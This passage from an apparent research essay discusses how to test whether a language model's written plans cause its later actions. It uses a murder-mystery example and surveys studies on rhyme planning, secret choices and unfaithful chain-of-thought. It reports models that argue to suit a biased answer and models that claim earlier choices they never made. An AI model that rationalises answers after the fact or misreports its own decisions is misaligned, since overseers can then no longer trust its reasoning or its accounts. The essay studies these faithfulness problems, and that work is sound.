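Limited access to models' reasoning seriously restricts within-trace tests. Napa and colleagues couldn't include the leading proprietary models because their APIs don't let users supply the model's reasoning. An experimenter may be able to change a plan in the visible part of a conversation, but any encrypted reasoning in the original trace may still contain the old plan. Leaving that reasoning out removes part of the history that the test was meant to preserve. Separate sessions avoid this problem, so they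 may be the only practical option for some of the most capable models.

### Carrying a verdict back to the original session

Suppose the model makes the cook the killer in 90% of fresh sessions that receive an outline naming the cook. When the experimenter makes the same change in the original session, just before chapter seven, the model exposes the cook only 55% of the time. These figures are invented, but a gap like this would be unsurprising and could arise in at least three ways.

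The plan might have exactly the same influence in both settings, while the rest of the original trace favours the doctor. To see how, suppose that only the doctor and the cook can be the killer and that a fresh session without an outline picks each half the time. An outline that produces the cook 90% of the time raises the odds of whichever character it names by a factor of 9. In the original session, the odds of the cook are 55 to 45, or about 1.2 to 1. If the outline still multiplies the odds by 9, the history must multiply the odds of the doctor by

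9 ÷ (55/45) ≈ 7.4

The second possibility is that the history doesn't favour either version of the outline, but the model uses the outline less after writing so much other text. Or the model might normally follow its outline closely but treat the edited version as unreliable, as GPT-OSS-20B seemed to do with altered sums.

All three explanations fit the 55%, but they predict different results if the experimenter also runs the original session both with its original outline and without an outline.

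| Original session | The history favours the doctor | The outline has less influence | The model distrusts the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited outline: cook | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Original outline: doctor | 99% | 55% | 90% |
| No outline: doctor | 88% | 50% | 50% |

These predictions come from a very simple model, and real traces could involve all three effects. But they show why the edited outline alone can't explain the gap.

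The same influence can also produce different changes in percentage points. If the history favours the doctor, changing the outline raises the rate of the cook from 10% to 90% in a fresh session, a difference of 80 points. In the original session, it raises the rate from about 1.5% to 55%, a difference of about 53.5 points, yet the odds increase 81-fold in both cases. An experimenter should therefore report the change in odds alongside the swapped-plan effect in percentage points, although odds are hard to estimate accurately when one outcome is rare.

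The 90% and 55% figures don't measure how often the outline caused the ending in ordinary stories. In an unedited session, the outline and the history both point to the doctor, and either alone might have been enough to produce that ending. When the model still exposes the doctor after the edit, the outline may have contributed to the original ending even though the model didn't need it.

### Making the same change in both settings

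A combined design would make the same edit to the plan in fresh sessions and in the original trace, then restore the history in stages to find where the plan's effect changes. No published study appears to have done this.

The experimenter runs an ordinary session and saves everything up to the point where the model is about to write chapter seven. The experimenter then needs a version of the outline that names the cook as the killer. Ideally, the model writes this version itself when the experimenter resamples from a point before the killer's name. If it never names the cook, the experimenter can ask for a story in which the cook is the killer, let the model write its reasoning and outline, and move the outline into the original trace. This adapts Macar and colleagues' method of moving reasoning into a prompt without a hint. The two outlines should otherwise be the same.

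The model then writes chapter seven many times in each of the following contexts, with the original outline, the edited outline and no outline.

| What the model reads besides the request and any outline | What it could mean if the plan's effect falls at this stage |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | This is the starting point |
| The first six chapters | The story already points to the original killer |
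| The chapters and the reasoning written after the outline | The model has restated its original choice |
| The whole original trace | The reasoning behind the outline still favours the original killer |

The top row is a separate-session test and the bottom row is a within-trace test. The rows between them help explain any difference. For example, if the effect falls sharply when the later reasoning is put back, the experimenter can change the killer's name in that reasoning too. If the effect then recovers, the restatements of the original name were probably counteracting the edit to the outline.

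The experimenter has to keep the instruction and the position of the outline the same across the rows, since a model may treat an outline in a user's message as an instruction and one in its own earlier text as a draft. For an agent, the experimenter also has to restore the files and tools to their state just before the step, because editing the history doesn't undo work the agent has already done.

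Another control is an edit that shouldn't change who the killer is, such as a new name for the hotel cat. If this edit makes the model less likely to expose the doctor, editing itself has disturbed the model. The control may not detect when the model treats one particular change as unreliable, so the experimenter should also compare edited outlines with outlines resampled from the model.

If swapping the outline has a large effect in both the top and bottom rows, the original session's actions depend on its plan, at least for this choice and this kind of task. A large effect only in the top row means a fresh session can follow the text, but in the original session either something else determines the actions or the model doesn't accept the edit. A large effect could also appear only in the bottom row if the outline, like the line about the white coat, is clear only to a model that can still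 read its earlier reasoning.

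## Could the behaviour come from a plan the model never wrote?

If the model unmasks the doctor in chapter seven whatever the outline says, it may have chosen that ending earlier in the session without writing it down. The plan would then be a representation in the network's internal activity, formed as the model reads and writes. Alternatively, the model's weights may dispose it to choose the doctor in every session. An experimenter can't swap either the representation or the disposition by editing text.

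### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence for an unwritten plan comes from a rhyming couplet. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word, without much forethought, and found a rhyme when it needed one.

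To check, the researchers looked at the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to appear with a particular word or idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "a powerful habit". The earlier words in the line changed too, so the features had influenced how the model built up to the rhyme. Intervening at other positions in the prompt didn't change the rhyme.

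In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected features for a new word, such as "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some features, or the model may not always plan.

### Planning or improvisation

A model could also write a good couplet by choosing the rhyme at the last moment. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set two criteria for distinguishing planning from this. First, a feature active at an early position must correspond to a specific later word, which they check by projecting the feature onto the vocabulary and looking for the word near the top of the resulting list. Second, weakening the feature at that position must change the next word, change at least one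 word in between, and remove the later word from the text. If the feature affects the later word only just before the model writes it, they call this improvisation.

They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria. Some features responded to sounds such as "et" and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab", and together these features seem to have selected "habit" at the end of the line. Both models produced a rhyme that makes sense, so a reader couldn't tell from the text alone that one planned and the other improvised.

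The same small model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which Python numbers as 1. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that leads to it. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. Of 60 tasks the model solved, they classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and reached no conclusion about the rest.

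They also drew no conclusion when the later word was already in the prompt, because the model might be reading it there. This limits what the method can reveal about written plans. If the outline names the doctor, a "doctor" feature in chapter seven could come from the model reading the outline.

### Preparing for a word

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter definition of planning, in which the internal representation must cause the model to write both the planned word and a context that makes the word fit. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call these forward and backward planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next anyway, so this isn't backward planning. But after "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to anticipate "accountant" to write "an" instead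 of "a".

They tested this on models from the Qwen-3 family. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Switching off features for words such as "accountant" made correct uses of "an" less likely, and boosting them corrected many mistakes.

In couplets, the models mostly planned forward only. When the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but they suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. So a change in the intervening words, which is part of the test Nainani and colleagues use, is not enough to show that a model was preparing for its ending.

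Being able to read a future word from a model's internal activity is even weaker evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, anyone can predict its later output, though the task needs no planning. *Where's the Plan? (2026)* distinguishes between positions where researchers can read the coming rhyme from the model's internal state and positions where replacing that state changes the rhyme.

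*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested whether Gemma 2 2B's internal state at a line break affects the rhyme of the next line. The test used pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. While the model read one poem, Jacopin replaced its entire internal state at the line break after that word with its state from the other poem. The two states differed, so the line break carried some information about the rhyme. But the fourth line took the other poem's rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance.

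Jacopin also injected features for a new word at the line break. In one set of tests, that word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end of the line didn't follow it. He tested models with up to 2.6 billion parameters and interprets the results as a limit on where the Claude finding applies, not as a refutation. Larger models may differ even within one family. According to *What's the plan? (2026)*, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" is active at the line break in Gemma2 9B, one of two positions where researchers can steer the rhyme.

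### An early plan may not last

A plan in the model's internal activity can also change as the model writes. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* proposes that a model at first relies heavily on its habits, because a prompt written by a person is less familiar to it than its own text. As more of its own text accumulates, the plan shifts and then settles.

To test this, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B write lists of 60 guesses at the heights of random people. They then tried to predict later guesses from the models' internal states. The predictions were worse for guesses further ahead. But predictions of the guess three places ahead improved as the list grew, eventually accounting for nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen.

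This fits the proposal, but repetition is a simpler explanation. The models always wrote their top-scoring token, so the lists could have fallen into a repeating pattern, which would make later numbers predictable without any planning.

In a second experiment, the models continued lists of random numbers. When the true average was 10, Llama's first new number averaged −1.9 after a list supplied by the researchers and 9.4 after a list it had written itself. But for some other averages, Llama's first number was less accurate after its own lists, and Qwen showed no significant differences.

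If the proposal is right, running the steps in separate sessions could make habits look stronger than they are in ordinary use. In the original session, the model has six chapters of its own text to settle its plan, but a fresh session contains only the task and an instruction.

### A choice the model only says it made

A model may also report a choice it hasn't made. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, showed ten numbered options to Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked which one they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across the ten options.

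The models could stick to a secret choice if it was in their context. When the prompt said "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", they put about 99.9% of the probability on that option. When a model picked an option by a random draw and the choice stayed in its history, it kept to that choice in about 99% of continuations.

Every run contained identical text up to and including "DONE", so the model was in the same internal state at that point each time. That state can't have held a 3 in one run and a 7 in another. If it had held the same number in every run, the later answers should have agreed.

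The same reasoning applies to the mystery. Suppose the user writes, "Decide who the killer is, but don't tell me," and the model replies, "Done." If 60 of 100 continuations from that point expose the doctor and 40 the cook, the model had a preference for the doctor but hadn't settled on a killer. If it later said it had the cook in mind all along, it would be making up an answer at that point rather than reporting an earlier decision.

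A reasoning model might write the killer's name in its private reasoning before it replies. The choice would then exist as text, and the model could keep to it as long as the software left that reasoning in the context. If the software removed the reasoning before the next turn, the model would have to choose again.

An experimenter can check for a choice the model never wrote down by copying the conversation and asking a different question in each copy. The prompts in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman (2026)* have a model host the game with a privately chosen word, then ask whether the secret word is a particular candidate. In the mystery, the experimenter could ask about the doctor in one copy, the cook in another, and so on for each guest. A model that had fixed on one killer should say yes in exactly one copy.

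### The same habit in every session

A disposition is easier to see across sessions than within one. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked a model opposite questions in separate prompts, without planting hints. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. The model correctly answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 responses, but it also wrongly answered no to the second in 126 of 200.

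The model changed its arguments to suit the answer, though each argument looks reasonable on its own. For the first question, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. For the second, it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

The researchers tested 4,834 pairs of questions on topics such as locations, dates and sizes, and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one question than on the other, and if the errors matched a general tendency to answer yes or no to questions of that type. The table gives the results for some of the models.

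| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a small thinking budget | 0.04% |

These models are all fairly old, and the strict criteria leave out weaker biases. The low rates also come from factual questions, where habit has little influence on a model that knows the answer. Nothing in a ski-hotel mystery makes the doctor a wrong choice, so habit could have more influence there.

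Arcuschin and colleagues think the models often lean towards an answer first and then argue for it, but they haven't established this. Changing the order of the places or dates in a question might instead lead a model to recall different facts, which might then determine the answer. In the typical model, the reasoning in about half of the unfaithful pairs differed only in the facts cited. In another 18%, the model cited the same facts but reasoned differently, which a difference in recall can't explain. The researchers could also partly infer the bias from the models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

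The experiment didn't involve editing the arguments, so it doesn't show whether an argument influenced the answer once the model had written it. A habit could lead the model to write a biased argument that then determines the answer, just as a habit could lead it to name the doctor in an outline that it then follows.

If a habit is stable, a model might be able to predict it from another session. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. On simple tasks, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour did, but this advantage didn't extend to more complex tasks.

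An outline also predicts what the model will write, and the no-plan arm measures how accurate that prediction is when the sessions that write the chapters can't read the outline. An experimenter could ask other fresh sessions to name the likely killer from the premise alone, without asking them to plan a story. If their answers match the no-plan chapters as often as the outlines do, writing an outline doesn't help the model predict what it will write. Even a perfect prediction wouldn't mean that a plan had passed from one session to another.

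### What a fresh session loses and keeps

Running each step in a separate session removes any representation the model formed in the session where it stated its plan, unless the text passed on recreates it. For example, if the outline mentions a missing syringe, a new session may start to favour the doctor as the culprit once it reads that line. Separate sessions don't remove the model's dispositions, because the same model runs in each one.

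A detail that the outline leaves open can help to separate these cases. Suppose the outline names the killer but not the weapon, and the original session chooses a ski pole in 80 of 100 continuations. The experimenter removes parts of the context and counts ski poles again. These numbers are invented:

| What the model reads | Habit alone | The outline suggests it | The earlier reasoning suggests it |
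|---|---|---|---|
| The whole original context | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| The task and the outline | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| The task alone | 80 | 30 | 30 |

In the last column, the ski pole comes from something in the reasoning that the experimenter didn't pass on. The reasoning needn't mention a ski pole, since a remark about the victim's rivalry with a skiing champion might be enough.

This comparison shows which text the choice depends on, but not when the model makes the choice. The model could write the same chapter whether it favours the ski pole from the first sentence of the session and prepares for it, or chooses it only when it reaches the point where a weapon is needed.

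### What internal measurements can add

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can test when it settles on the killer. In the no-plan arm, they could look for a "doctor" feature at the start of chapter seven and suppress it there. If the clues and the killer both change, the model was probably working towards the doctor. If suppressing the feature has an effect only just before the name appears, the model probably improvised. These sessions never received the outline, so the results would avoid some of the ambiguity that arises when the name is already in the context, but researchers would also have to keep the doctor out of the premise.

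Researchers can also change an internal representation without changing any of the words in the context. Jacopin did this by replacing the state at the line break, and a similar test could transfer the state from a session that had read an outline naming the cook. If the cook then became the killer more often, the internal state would have influenced the ending without any change to the text. Transferring a session's own state back into it should have no effect, and it had none in Jacopin's tests.

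A simpler measurement is the probability the model gives each name just before it writes one. This separates the model's preference from chance in sampling. Shkolnikov found that models sometimes gave a false answer despite giving the true one a higher probability, because the decoder happened to sample the less likely word. A single chapter that exposes the cook could likewise come from a model that gave the doctor a higher probability.

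Internal measurements depend heavily on the tools used. In one of Jacopin's tests, injecting a different feature raised the effect on the target word from 3.5 times the baseline to 33,860 times, though the model still gave the word a probability of less than 1%. If researchers find no plan, they may have looked for the wrong feature. They also need access to the model's weights, which developers of most leading models don't release. The experiments on rhymes follow a plan across a few words, whereas a plan for chapter seven would have to last for thousands.
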